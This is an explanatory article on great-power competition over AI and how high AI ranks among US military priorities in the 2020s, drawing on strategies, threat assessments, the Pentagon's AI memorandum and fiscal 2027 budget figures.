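# Great-power competition over advanced AI and where AI ranks among US military priorities in the 2020s

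## Background: who sets military priorities and what it means to rank AI

Great-power competition is long-term rivalry among the strongest states over military, economic and technological strength. In the 2020s the main rivals are the United States and China, which compete over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), among other things. The AI contest centres on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies, mostly American or Chinese, build these models, and armed forces and intelligence agencies increasingly use them.

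US officials often call AI a top priority and describe its development as a race. Three questions bear on whether they are right. How high do the United States and its rivals rank AI among their military priorities? Does the prospect of a cyber advantage (a lead in finding, exploiting or repairing software weaknesses that a rival cannot soon match) raise that ranking? And does rivalry between states make AI develop faster? These questions need separate answers. A government could rank AI above every other technology and still do little to speed up its development, because private companies do most of the building. Fear of a foreign rival could also push those companies to move faster even if the military itself spent little.

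### Who sets US priorities

No office in Washington keeps a single ranked list of military priorities. The president comes closest to having the last word. Congress created the National Security Council (NSC) in 1947 to advise the president and coordinate domestic, foreign and military policy, according to *The National Security Council*, a briefing by the non-partisan Congressional Research Service. The NSC mainly advises. Presidents can let its members make some decisions when they agree, but keep the most important ones for themselves, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

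In most administrations, a dispute between departments goes through a series of committees, from deputy assistant secretaries up to the cabinet, and officials try to settle it at the lowest level they can. Kelly Adams-Smith, a retired diplomat who helped run the NSC's paperwork and meetings from 2011 to 2013, argues that this process had largely broken down by 2026. The staff had shrunk, formal meetings had become rare, and Marco Rubio was serving as both national security adviser and Secretary of State. Adams-Smith favors the older system, and the administration replies that cabinet members who get along need less coordination. In either case, fewer trade-offs between AI and other goals now go through a formal process that leaves records, so it is harder for outsiders to work out the government's priorities.

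The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since 2025, has a formal procedure for turning strategy into a budget. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes how it works. Policy officials first use the president's National Security Strategy and the strategies of the Secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to write guidance on where to invest and where to cut. The military departments and defence agencies then each draw up a five-year funding plan and convert its first year into a budget estimate. Central staff review the plans, the Secretary can order changes, and the result usually reaches Congress in February as part of the president's budget request. The cycle typically starts more than two years before the department spends the money. In 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended replacing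 the whole procedure, partly to tie spending more closely to strategy.

The military services have great weight in this process because their departments write the largest plans. A Secretary who wants AI to come first has to persuade the Army, Navy and Air Force to give up some ships, aircraft or troops for it, or overrule them in the review. The Pentagon's research chief, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, has a narrower job. Emil Michael, who holds the post, is also the department's chief technology officer and is responsible for keeping US forces technologically ahead, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. His office maintains the list of critical technology areas that guides research and engineering investment. Since August 2025, the Pentagon's central AI office (renamed the Super Intelligence Office in 2026) has also reported to him, according to ExecutiveGov's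 *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

The military and the intelligence agencies share responsibility for cyber operations. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own encryption, while Cyber Command conducts military operations in computer networks. General Joshua Rudd runs both. He therefore answers to both Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, as Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026) reports. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order President Trump issued in June 2026, also gives civilian departments a role. It assigns work on the secure deployment of frontier models jointly to the Treasury, the Secretary of War acting through the NSA's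 director, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through that department's cybersecurity agency.

The Director of National Intelligence heads the US intelligence agencies, acts as the president's principal intelligence adviser and manages the main intelligence budget. The Pentagon manages a separate budget for tactical military intelligence. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that Clayton took office in August 2026 and that in October Trump also put him in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal work on AI and has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. Michael is a member of the force.

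Congress can overturn any ranking the executive branch sets. The president's budget is only a request, and legislators decide what each programme receives. They also pass a yearly defence authorisation act, to which they attach their own policies. In late 2026, members of both parties were trying to use that bill to tighten controls on chip exports to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats won both houses in that November's elections, so from January 2027 a Republican president will need funding from a Democratic Congress.

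### Declared, resourced and revealed rank

The term "national security" has a broad meaning. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress and National Security* includes AI among several emerging technologies in a list that also covers critical minerals, public health and transnational crime, and it suggests that members of Congress check how each speaker is using the term. Readers therefore learn little about AI's rank from a claim that it "matters for national security", and three other measures are more informative.

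Declared rank is the priority that strategies, threat assessments and officials' statements give AI, and it can be very high. After technology executives met Trump at the White House in September 2026, Clayton reported a consensus that American leadership in AI was "the most important thing for national security" (The Tribune, *Inaugurating the era of Super Intelligence*). Statements like this are easy to make, and an official can soon say the same about something else. They still have some effect, since subordinates take them as instructions and planners start from the published strategies.

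AI's resourced rank is its place among military priorities as measured by money, staff and organisational authority. Its revealed rank is the place shown by a government's choices when it must give up one goal for another and outsiders can observe which it chose.

These measures can diverge widely. Suppose a country's defence ministry publishes a strategy that names quantum sensors as its first priority. That year it spends $100 billion on equipment: $35 billion on submarines, $30 billion on fighter aircraft, $20 billion on missile defence, $12 billion on satellites and $3 billion on quantum sensors. Quantum sensors therefore rank first in the strategy but fifth in spending. A foreign government then offers to drop its tariffs in exchange for the right to buy the sensors' key component, and the country's government refuses. The refusal shows that it values its lead in sensors above the tariff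 cut, but not how it would choose between sensors and submarines.

Strategy documents can reflect priorities that budget figures miss. Submarines are expensive and software is comparatively cheap, so a decisive technology can take up a small part of a budget, especially when private investors have already paid to develop it. Budgets also lag. Because the Pentagon's budget cycle starts so early, its spending in 2026 partly reflects what planners believed in 2024, and AI changes quickly. Observed choices are the closest thing to a real test, but they are rare, they compare only the two goals that happened to conflict, and governments make them for mixed reasons. A ministry might block an export because it wants to protect its country's lead, or because a domestic manufacturer lobbied for the ban.

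### What counts as an arms race

An arms race is a competition in which each side builds up faster because the other does. An air force that replaces thirty-year-old jets as they wear out is modernising, and it would buy the new ones even if its rival bought nothing. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete for customers, staff and investment, and they would have reason to hurry even if China had no AI industry. From a distance, both cases look like an arms race, because spending rises on both sides and new systems appear at shorter intervals. But in an arms race the first state would slow down if its rival did, whereas the air force and the companies would carry on much as before.

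Nobody can run that experiment on the United States and China, so researchers study the question indirectly, through the timing of decisions, the reasons decision-makers gave, earlier rivalries and mathematical models. A looser term, race dynamics, refers to the incentives that a rival's progress gives a developer or a state to spend more, move faster or take more risk. These incentives can arise even between two companies in the same city.

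Official language does not distinguish between these things. When Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for using AI in science, in November 2025, he wrote that America was "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI (reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*). A few weeks later, at the launch of a chatbot service for Pentagon staff, Michael said that there was "no prize for second place" (reported by Perez in *Pentagon Launches New GenAI.mil Platform*). Both men described a contest with a finishing line. An arms race need not have one, and the two sides may keep matching each other until one tires or they strike a bargain. Neither remark establishes that Washington would have moved more slowly without a rival, which is the point at issue.

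### The path to 2024

The Pentagon looked to AI to counter rival powers well before today's models existed. In November 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the effort that became the Third Offset Strategy. An "offset" is a technical lead that makes up for an opponent's advantage in numbers or geography. Nuclear weapons provided the first in the 1950s, and stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons provided the second from the 1970s. Deputy Secretary Robert Work, who led the third effort, expected autonomous systems and close teamwork between people and machines to provide the next lead, this time over China and Russia.

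In April 2017 Work set up the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven. Drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and the team's first job was to supply software that picked out vehicles, people and buildings. Google worked on the project but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested. The Pentagon still uses a system called Maven. In June 2018 it also set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to spread such tools across all the services. Four years later it folded the center into a larger office for data and AI.

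Congress, meanwhile, wanted a strategy for the country as well as for the Pentagon. In 2018 it created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, with Work as vice chair. The commission's final report, published in March 2021, warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in an age of AI, and urged the Pentagon to be ready by 2025.

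Most of these measures were meant to speed up American AI development. In October 2022 the Commerce Department also tried to slow China's, with export controls that barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Because the controls cost American companies business in a very large market, they are early evidence of AI's revealed rank, whatever effect they had on Chinese AI.

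OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months later, and official attention moved from special-purpose military software to general-purpose models. President Biden's main response was Executive Order 14110 (2023), which required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. He also used it to commission a memorandum on AI and national security, which he signed in October 2024. In the memorandum, Biden told defence and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models more quickly and to help protect American AI companies from foreign spies. A companion framework prohibited certain uses, including removing humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office. Within the week, he issued an order making it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025).

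### From "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

In autumn 2026 the US government stopped calling the technology AI. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on September 22 that the word "artificial" made it "sound fake". A week later he signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, reports, websites and policy documents. According to Simkins (2026), in *A ‘super’ rebrand*, the Navy applied the rule in October to documents ranging from operation orders to wargame papers but still cites existing laws as Congress wrote them. In November Trump said the Securities and Exchange Commission would make the term mandatory too. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’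 term* (2026) noted that a binding rule would probably require a formal rulemaking and could face a free-speech challenge.

Trump's order gave "Super Intelligence" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law, and older regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that the legal definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, so a simple forecasting program can qualify alongside a frontier model. Trump's science adviser had sixty days to propose a new definition for Congress to consider.

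"AI" remains the more useful word for an account of the whole decade because American statutes, foreign governments and nearly all the documents from before the change use it. Since September 2026, US officials have used "Super Intelligence" in their remarks and in office names to mean AI of any strength. That term also had an earlier meaning, and Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, called it "an existing term of art". Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in every domain, and Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* gives both this meaning and the official one. Some experts consider the government's usage more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

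## What US strategies and threat assessments say about AI's rank

US strategy documents mostly treat AI as a means to goals such as protecting the homeland, deterring China and maintaining a working nuclear arsenal. Officials want AI because they expect it to help with all of these goals. This makes AI's declared rank hard to judge, because AI can be vital without being listed as a goal, and a strategy can mention it in every chapter even if officials would not give up other weapons, such as submarines, to get it.

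### Defence and security strategies from 2018 to 2026

The Pentagon writes a National Defense Strategy about every four years, and the president issues a broader National Security Strategy. In the January 2018 defence strategy, Defense Secretary James Mattis made long-term competition with China and Russia the principal priority, ahead of terrorism. He named AI among the technologies that were changing war, along with robotics, biotechnology, hypersonic missiles, and laser and microwave weapons. The strategy separately listed eight kinds of capability to modernise, with nuclear forces first and "advanced autonomous systems", which covered AI, seventh.

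President Biden's Defense Secretary, Lloyd Austin, set four priorities in October 2022: defending the homeland, deterring strategic attacks, deterring aggression (by China first, then Russia), and building a resilient force and defence industry. AI fell under the last. Austin wanted the Pentagon to be a "fast-follower" in AI, adopting what companies had already developed for commercial customers, while funding its own research in fields such as hypersonics that have few civilian buyers. The Pentagon could still consider AI vital while relying on companies to develop it.

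The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) begins by attacking earlier strategies as "laundry lists" that failed to set priorities. It then lists twelve things the country wants. Survival comes "first and foremost", followed by protection from attack and foreign influence, control of the borders, and resilient infrastructure. A powerful military comes fifth, and a modern nuclear deterrent with new missile defences sixth. The economy, the industrial base and energy are next. Scientific and technological leadership comes tenth, in an entry that does not mention AI.

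AI first appears in a second list, of five core foreign-policy interests. The fifth is that US technology and standards, "particularly in AI, biotech, and quantum computing", should "drive the world forward". The White House described all five as vital interests that come before any others, so fifth place does not imply low priority. This interest is also the closest any of these strategies comes to treating leadership in AI as a goal in its own right. When the administration explicitly ranked its priorities, though, it put other subjects first. It called border security "the primary element of national security" and said industrial strength would become the highest priority of economic policy.

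Hegseth's National Defense Strategy followed in January 2026 with four lines of effort: defend the homeland, deter China, make allies carry more of the burden, and rebuild the defence industrial base. It places nuclear modernisation under the first and mentions AI under the fourth, among the advances the department means to adopt as it expands production.

Homeland defence was the first objective in all three Pentagon strategies, but the largest change between Austin's and Hegseth's was in what that objective meant. Austin tied it to the growing threat from China, whereas Hegseth included border security, drug traffickers and missile defence under it.

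The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy*, published in August 2026, gives the most specific official ranking of AI as a military technology. It lists three "priority areas" for battlefield dominance: undersea warfare, space, and AI and autonomy. These come from a passage in the president's strategy that also named nuclear forces and quantum computing. A second group of "other areas" contains air superiority, long-range strike, and the networks for command, intelligence and cyber operations. This puts AI in the upper of two tiers and cyber in the lower, although the document also makes protection against cyberattack part of homeland defence.

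The aims also differ within the upper tier. The administration wants "clear technological superiority" under the sea and in space, but only "competitive advantage" in AI. Its ambition for AI may be lower, or it may have recognised that AI is a fast-moving commercial field in which no country can count on a lasting lead.

The science strategy also gives AI priority as insurance against surprise. The White House grouped AI with biotechnology and quantum technology as fields whose military effects and timing remain uncertain, and noted that artificial general intelligence could bring "fundamentally new opportunities and threats". It wanted the United States to lead in these fields so that a breakthrough elsewhere would not catch the country unprepared. That reasoning could justify heavy investment in AI even if its military uses are not yet clear. The strategy is more cautious about competition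 in general than most official rhetoric. It warns against contests in which a capable rival can answer each American move with less effort, and accepts that mutual restraint sometimes serves US interests, as with the bans on biological and chemical weapons, though it does not use AI as an example.

### From fourteen critical technologies to six

AI's rank seems easier to find in the Pentagon's list of critical technology areas, which is short and has AI at the top. Before November 2025, the list had fourteen entries. *Department of Defense Narrows R&D Priorities List* (McKenzie, 2025) presents them in their three official groups: four "seed areas", such as quantum science; seven "effective adoption areas", including "trusted AI and autonomy"; and three areas specific to defence (hypersonics, directed energy, and integrated sensing and cyber).

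Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, cut the list to six priorities. "Fourteen priorities in truth means no priorities at all," he said in the video announcement (Breaking Defense, *From lasers to logistics*). In his May testimony to a House subcommittee, *Science and Technology Posture* (Michael, 2026), he added that the long list had diluted resources, confused industry and slowed progress. He had also complained that each new technology chief tended to add entries, so the list would never stop growing.

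Trevor Tiedeman, one of Michael's officials, told Breaking Defense that his office had used three criteria to choose areas. An area had to fit Hegseth's priorities, suit "sprints" (projects with fixed milestones that deliver something usable in 12 to 36 months), and need coordination across the department by someone of Michael's rank. Only the first criterion has much to do with importance. A decisive technology could fail the second because it needs fifteen years, or the third because the Navy already handles it well alone.

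According to McKenzie, Michael also described a "pyramid hierarchy" at a conference before the cut, in which areas off the list would keep some effort and budget. He wanted to concentrate on what his office could deliver soon and leave longer-term work to universities and DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. Several of the dropped areas also continue within the new ones. The table lists the six new areas in the order Michael gave in his testimony. "Possibly" marks cases where Breaking Defense suggested where an old area had likely moved, but the Pentagon had not confirmed it.

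| New area | Purpose | Old areas it absorbs |
|---|---|---|
| Applied artificial intelligence | AI for combat, intelligence and office work | Trusted AI and autonomy; possibly parts of advanced computing and human-machine interfaces |
| Biomanufacturing | Making materials with living organisms | Biotechnology; possibly parts of renewable energy |
| Contested logistics technologies | Supplying forces that are under attack | Possibly parts of renewable energy |
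| Quantum and battlefield information dominance | Communicating and navigating despite jamming | Quantum science, future wireless, integrated sensing and cyber; possibly network systems and space |
| Scaled directed energy | Producing laser and microwave weapons in quantity | Directed energy |
| Scaled hypersonics | Producing missiles faster than Mach 5 in quantity | Hypersonics |

The Pentagon lists its six technology priorities alphabetically, so AI's first place doesn't show that it outranks the others. Under its old title, "trusted AI and autonomy", AI would come last, below hypersonics, without any change in the Pentagon's priorities. The White House's science strategy also lists its twelve "enabling technologies" alphabetically, with AI second, behind advanced manufacturing.

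The text around a list is usually better evidence of priority than the order of its items. In his testimony, Michael spent five paragraphs on AI and one on each of the other areas. That suggests real emphasis, although he was addressing a subcommittee responsible for cyber and information technology and had a popular new chatbot service, GenAI.mil, to present. He also called hypersonics "a top modernization priority", and the word "top" does not rank competing programmes when an official applies it to several of them.

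Michael's list covers technologies that need development, so it omits submarines, warheads and ammunition. Even if the list were strictly ranked with AI first, it would not show whether the Pentagon values AI above a new ballistic-missile submarine. The list also no longer has a separate entry for cyber, which Michael's office folded into the quantum and communications area. That is evidence against the idea that hopes of a cyber advantage were driving AI's rank in late 2025, but it is weak because the list does not govern the NSA or Cyber Command.

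### The AI memorandum of January 2026

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth sent senior leaders a six-page AI strategy for the Department of War (2026). He directed the whole department to become an "AI-first" fighting force, which in his account means redesigning its methods as if today's AI had existed when officers first wrote them. Most of the memorandum consists of orders with deadlines, and seven "Pace-Setting Projects" make up its core:

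- **Swarm Forge** pairs elite combat units with technology companies to find, test and expand new ways of fighting with AI and against it.
- **Agent Network** develops AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision, to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target.
- **Ender's Foundry** builds faster and better combat simulations.
- **Open Arsenal** aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours instead of years.
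- **Project Grant** is meant to replace "static postures" in deterrence with "dynamic pressure", a phrase that Hegseth does not explain.
- **GenAI.mil** gives commercial AI models to the department's three million military and civilian staff.
- **Enterprise Agents** applies AI agents to administrative work.

Each project has a single accountable leader, who reports progress monthly to the Deputy Secretary and Michael. Hegseth wanted first demonstrations within six months. He also gave every military department, combatant command and defence agency 30 days to name at least three more projects to follow the same model. He wanted the six critical technology areas to keep pace too, but his three examples (autonomy, advanced manufacturing, and the disruption of enemy command and targeting networks) are not titles on Michael's list, which was then less than two months old.

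Hegseth was prepared to change normal procedure to get new AI models quickly. He told the Pentagon's central AI office to arrange with suppliers that their latest models could be in military use within 30 days of public release, and he made this a primary criterion for future purchases. He argued that the Pentagon would otherwise be working with models that were months or years old. Companies release new versions several times a year, so the department would have to repeat its security approval and testing within weeks each time.

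A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" under Michael is supposed to make that possible. It can waive any requirement not set by statute and pass other obstacles up for a quick decision. Hegseth's list of possible obstacles includes rules on data sharing, security authorisation, contracting and hiring, but also testing and certification. Officials who refuse the AI office's requests for data must justify themselves to Michael within seven days. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review. The memorandum comes closest to a trade-off here, because an officer who ignores AI could lose funding for other activities.

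Hegseth also wanted models free of supplier usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. He gave the acquisition chief 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, which would prevent suppliers from restricting military use beyond what the law requires. The demand led to a dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

In the memorandum's most quoted sentence, Hegseth told staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what people intend, but in Pentagon documents the word more often means agreement among offices. Hegseth did not define it, and the surrounding sentences concern learning speed and adoption rates, so he may have meant that units should not wait for everyone to agree. If he meant the technical sense, he was telling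 commanders to field systems that might not behave as intended. He did not estimate either risk, and nothing in the memorandum shows that moving too slowly is the greater one.

The document is strong evidence of race dynamics but much weaker evidence of an arms race in the strict sense. Hegseth gave competition as the reason for taking more risk and used the phrase "AI arms race", but he named no rival country. He wrote that the pace of commercial innovation in America's private sector was fuelling the race, and that the US military already led its adversaries in adopting AI. The public text describes a department struggling to keep up with Silicon Valley at least as much as with China, though a classified annex may contain more about China.

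### The annual threat assessments

US intelligence agencies must by law give Congress a public assessment of worldwide threats each year. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes the assessment, which focuses on the coming twelve months. AI's place in it has changed over three consecutive editions.

ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024) warns that the order of its topics "does not necessarily indicate their relative importance". It covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea first, then regional conflicts. AI comes later, in a subsection on disruptive technology that also covers biotechnology and stealth materials. The analysts expected AI to have large economic effects and listed dangers including deepfakes, AI-generated computer viruses and new chemical weapons.

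A year later, under a new administration, ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) omitted the warning about order and opened with drug cartels, terrorists and other criminals. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that cartels and gangs were what "most immediately and directly threaten the United States", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. The assessment's table of contents has no entry for technology, and AI appears mainly in the chapter on China. Analysts judged that Beijing almost certainly has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. They also expected the Chinese military to use language models for fake news and online deception.

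ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), completed in March, brought back technology as a main heading. Under "Technological Challenges", AI and quantum computing each have their own section. The assessment calls AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and names China as the most capable competitor. It notes that armed forces had already used AI to choose targets and speed up decisions in recent conflicts, and insists that humans keep control of the machines.

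That edition comes close to ranking threats when it names the "top concerns" for the homeland: organised crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist terrorism, competition among major powers, and weapons of mass destruction. AI is not among them. Lawfare, a website on national security law, likewise summarised the main homeland concerns as cartels, migration and terrorism, and placed AI in a separate category. The Defense Post was therefore wrong to headline its article on the assessment *AI Tops National Security Threat List in 2026 US Intel Report*.

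AI's early position in the 2026 threat assessment is weak evidence that it ranks high. Gabbard (2026) told senators that the assessment followed the structure of priorities in the president's security strategy. The fuller quotation in Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 2026 threat assessment* shows she meant that threats to the homeland came first and global risks after them. AI starts on page 12 and weapons of mass destruction on page 17, yet of the two, only the weapons are a top concern. AI takes up about one page out of 34.

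The headline of Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) is stronger than the article itself, which describes AI as a major subtheme and a force that affects all the other threats. The article also describes AI as far more prominent than in the two previous editions of the threat assessment. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, also sees a structural shift and calls this the first edition with a dedicated section on technological challenges. This is true of the main headings, at least compared with 2024, when technology had only a subsection.

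Some of the change was political. In 2024 intelligence officials spoke at length about AI-made disinformation and election interference. By 2026 the subject had almost vanished from the hearing and the assessment, as Defense One and Kozlowskyj both observed, although the technology for it had improved. Defense One connected the silence to the administration's wider effort to shut down government work against misinformation. Changes in attention to AI can therefore reflect what an administration wants to talk about as well as what its analysts have found.

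The 2026 edition also contains little about AI and hacking. The section on AI mentions in one clause that the technology could influence offensive and defensive cyber operations. The section on cyber threats, which covers China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and criminal gangs, does not mention AI. At the hearing, Gabbard did describe an August 2025 data-extortion campaign in which the attackers used an AI tool against governments, hospitals and emergency services, according to Defense One. Classified versions may contain much more, but the public assessment gives hardly any sign that the prospect of a cyber advantage was already moving AI up the intelligence agencies' list in March 2026. A review in The National Interest (2026) praised the assessment's cyber analysis and called the document sharper than either of the administration's strategies, but faulted it for hedging on specific cyber operations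 then under way.

Threat assessments are not well suited to measuring AI's rank because they record dangers, and American officials see AI mainly as an area where the United States leads. A technology can be missing from the top concerns and still be the top priority for investment.

### What declared rank can show

These documents show that AI is among the leading military technologies. The White House put it in the upper tier in August 2026, Michael kept it when he dropped or merged most of his list, and Hegseth gave it its own strategy with named officials and dates. None of the documents compares AI with homeland defence, the deterrence of China or nuclear forces, so they do not show that it outranks them. Where they explicitly rank goals, something other than AI usually comes first.

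Officials also have reasons to exaggerate in these documents. Michael was speaking to legislators who help decide his budget. Hegseth wrote in the memorandum that he expected the best American talent to notice the department's faster pace, so he evidently had recruits in mind as well as his subordinates. The president's security strategy devotes a passage to his record as a peacemaker. Documents with such purposes tend to describe every programme they mention as critical, so the most informative sentences are the rare ones in which an official ranks one thing below another or tells someone to stop doing something.

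AI's declared rank can also change quickly. Six months after ODNI left AI out of its top concerns for the homeland, Clayton, who now heads that office, reported a consensus that put AI leadership first. AI had advanced in the meantime, but the two statements cannot be compared directly, because they had different speakers and audiences, and Clayton was discussing an American strength while the assessment was about dangers.

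Readers can allow for the persuasive aim of these documents by comparing them with spending. Kozlowskyj argues that the administration's cuts to federal technology research contradict the 2026 assessment, which presents leadership in AI and advanced chips as central to national security. She expects this to weaken the assessment's influence on policy. But her criticism concerns federal research as a whole, and the Pentagon's spending on AI could rise while that total falls.

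## Budgets, offices and staff: how much the Pentagon commits to AI

The Pentagon's latest budget request includes less money for research as a whole and far more for AI. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the department asked Congress for $25.7 billion for science and technology, 8% less than the year before, partly because some of the money had arrived early. It asked for $58.5 billion for AI, according to the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026). As of early December 2026, Congress had not settled the budget.

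### AI beside ships, warheads and missile defence

The request totals $1,450 billion, up from $1,009 billion in fiscal 2026 and $862 billion in fiscal 2025. The table gives the Department of War's figures for some of the largest categories, plus cyber. Some categories overlap (the Columbia-class submarine is both a ship and part of the nuclear force), so adding the rows would count some spending twice. Missile defence includes Golden Dome, a planned shield over the United States that would rely partly on weapons in space.

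| Purpose | 2027 request ($ billion) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Air power | 102.2 | 7.0% |
| Shipbuilding and maritime platforms | 87.2 | 6.0% |
| Missile defence | 85.8 | 5.9% |
| Nuclear forces | 71.4 | 4.9% |
| Space systems | 59.7 | 4.1% |
| AI and related command networks | 58.5 | 4.0% |
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | 54.0 | 3.7% |
| Critical munitions | 52.9 | 3.6% |
| Cyberspace activities | 20.5 | 1.4% |

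By this measure AI ranks below ships, missile defence and nuclear forces, but not far below. It would get about four-fifths as much as nuclear forces and nearly three times as much as cyber. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the comptroller's set of briefing slides, has separate pages on drones, nuclear forces, ships and missile defence, but none on AI.

AI looks more important when measured by growth. The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for it in fiscal 2025, less than a thirtieth of the 2027 figure. The two sums are hard to compare because $46.0 billion of the 2027 request is for a single programme, the "AI Arsenal", also called Sovereign AI Infrastructure. It had no funding in 2025 or 2026, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure*. The Pentagon wants its own supercomputers in hardened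 data centres, regional centres near its combatant commands, and containerised computing equipment that troops can take into the field. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) argues that this would be more efficient than the current practice, in which offices buy separate clusters of chips as they need them. The main budget book also says the aim is "to win the AI arms race".

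The Pentagon sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, already a large increase on earlier years, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The 2027 request is four times that. Most of the new money would go through the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a small office that tests drones and the software for coordinating them. Its budget would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, including money for defences against drones. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) described this as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

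### Why AI's share could be 0.8% or 7.8%

AI's share of the request depends on what counts as AI. A narrow definition covers software, data and models. Three items fit it: $6.8 billion to build AI into military systems and daily work, $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and a network for coordinating strikes, and $2.2 billion for research. In billions of dollars:

6.8 + 2.3 + 2.2 = 11.3

11.3 ÷ 1,450 = 0.8%

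A broad definition covers the whole AI total, including the data centres, and all autonomous and remotely operated systems:

58.5 + 54.0 = 112.5

112.5 ÷ 1,450 = 7.8%

The broad share is ten times the narrow one, mainly because it includes chips, buildings, aircraft and other physical equipment, which cost much more than software. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance initiative, which accounts for most of the autonomy money, sets aside $16.9 billion for unmanned systems, but also $13.5 billion for a logistics network and $4.3 billion for personnel, training and upkeep. Only $4.5 billion is for the software and testing that let autonomous machines work together. Adding that to the narrow definition would raise the share to 1.1%.

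The broad figure probably overstates the commitment to AI. Some remotely operated drones use little AI, software built into a drone may appear under both headings, and the Pentagon would spend the largest sums over several years.

Both shares are poor guides to AI's importance, because private investors pay for most of the technology, whereas taxpayers pay the full cost of a submarine. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it for AI data centres. That is about 35 times the Pentagon's narrow total for 2027.

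There is little sign in the request that hopes of a cyber advantage raised the total for AI. The clearest link in the public documents is a $500 million fund for Hegseth's pace-setting projects, with cyber operations listed as one of its four uses. But much may be hidden, because the NSA's money is largely in classified intelligence budgets and the Pentagon has not publicly described a further $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence".

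### Money that depends on Congress

The administration sought $1.1 trillion of its request through the annual spending bills. It hoped to get the other $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some budget measures by simple majority. At least $46.0 billion of the AI money and $39.2 billion of the autonomy money depended on reconciliation, compared with only $5.6 billion of the $65.8 billion for the Navy's main shipbuilding account.

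Funding AI through reconciliation does not necessarily mean that planners considered it expendable. The acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, said that reconciliation money is more flexible in its timing and suits one-off increases and technology that changes quickly. He added that it also contained "a lot of high priority things", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Golden Dome depended almost entirely on reconciliation. The choice was still risky, and it went badly. After the Republicans lost both houses of Congress in November, budget director Russell Vought said that the administration was no longer considering reconciliation for the coming year, according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*. He said the White House would look for "different vehicles" for the money.

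Without reconciliation funding, the AI request shrinks to at most $12.5 billion, less than the Pentagon wants for cyber. The request for autonomous systems shrinks to $14.8 billion, slightly more than the Pentagon sought for them the year before.

The Senate's appropriators saved some programmes by moving nearly $69 billion into the regular defence bill. They gave Golden Dome $9.4 billion, just over half of what the administration wanted, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Drones and counter-drone weapons got $6.2 billion, compared with the $53.6 billion the administration had sought through reconciliation. The senators may have doubted that a small office could spend so much so quickly. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill summary, *Defense, 2027*, opens with a list of significant investments that includes munitions, drones, missile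 defence and shipbuilding but not AI. House appropriators called the use of reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated".

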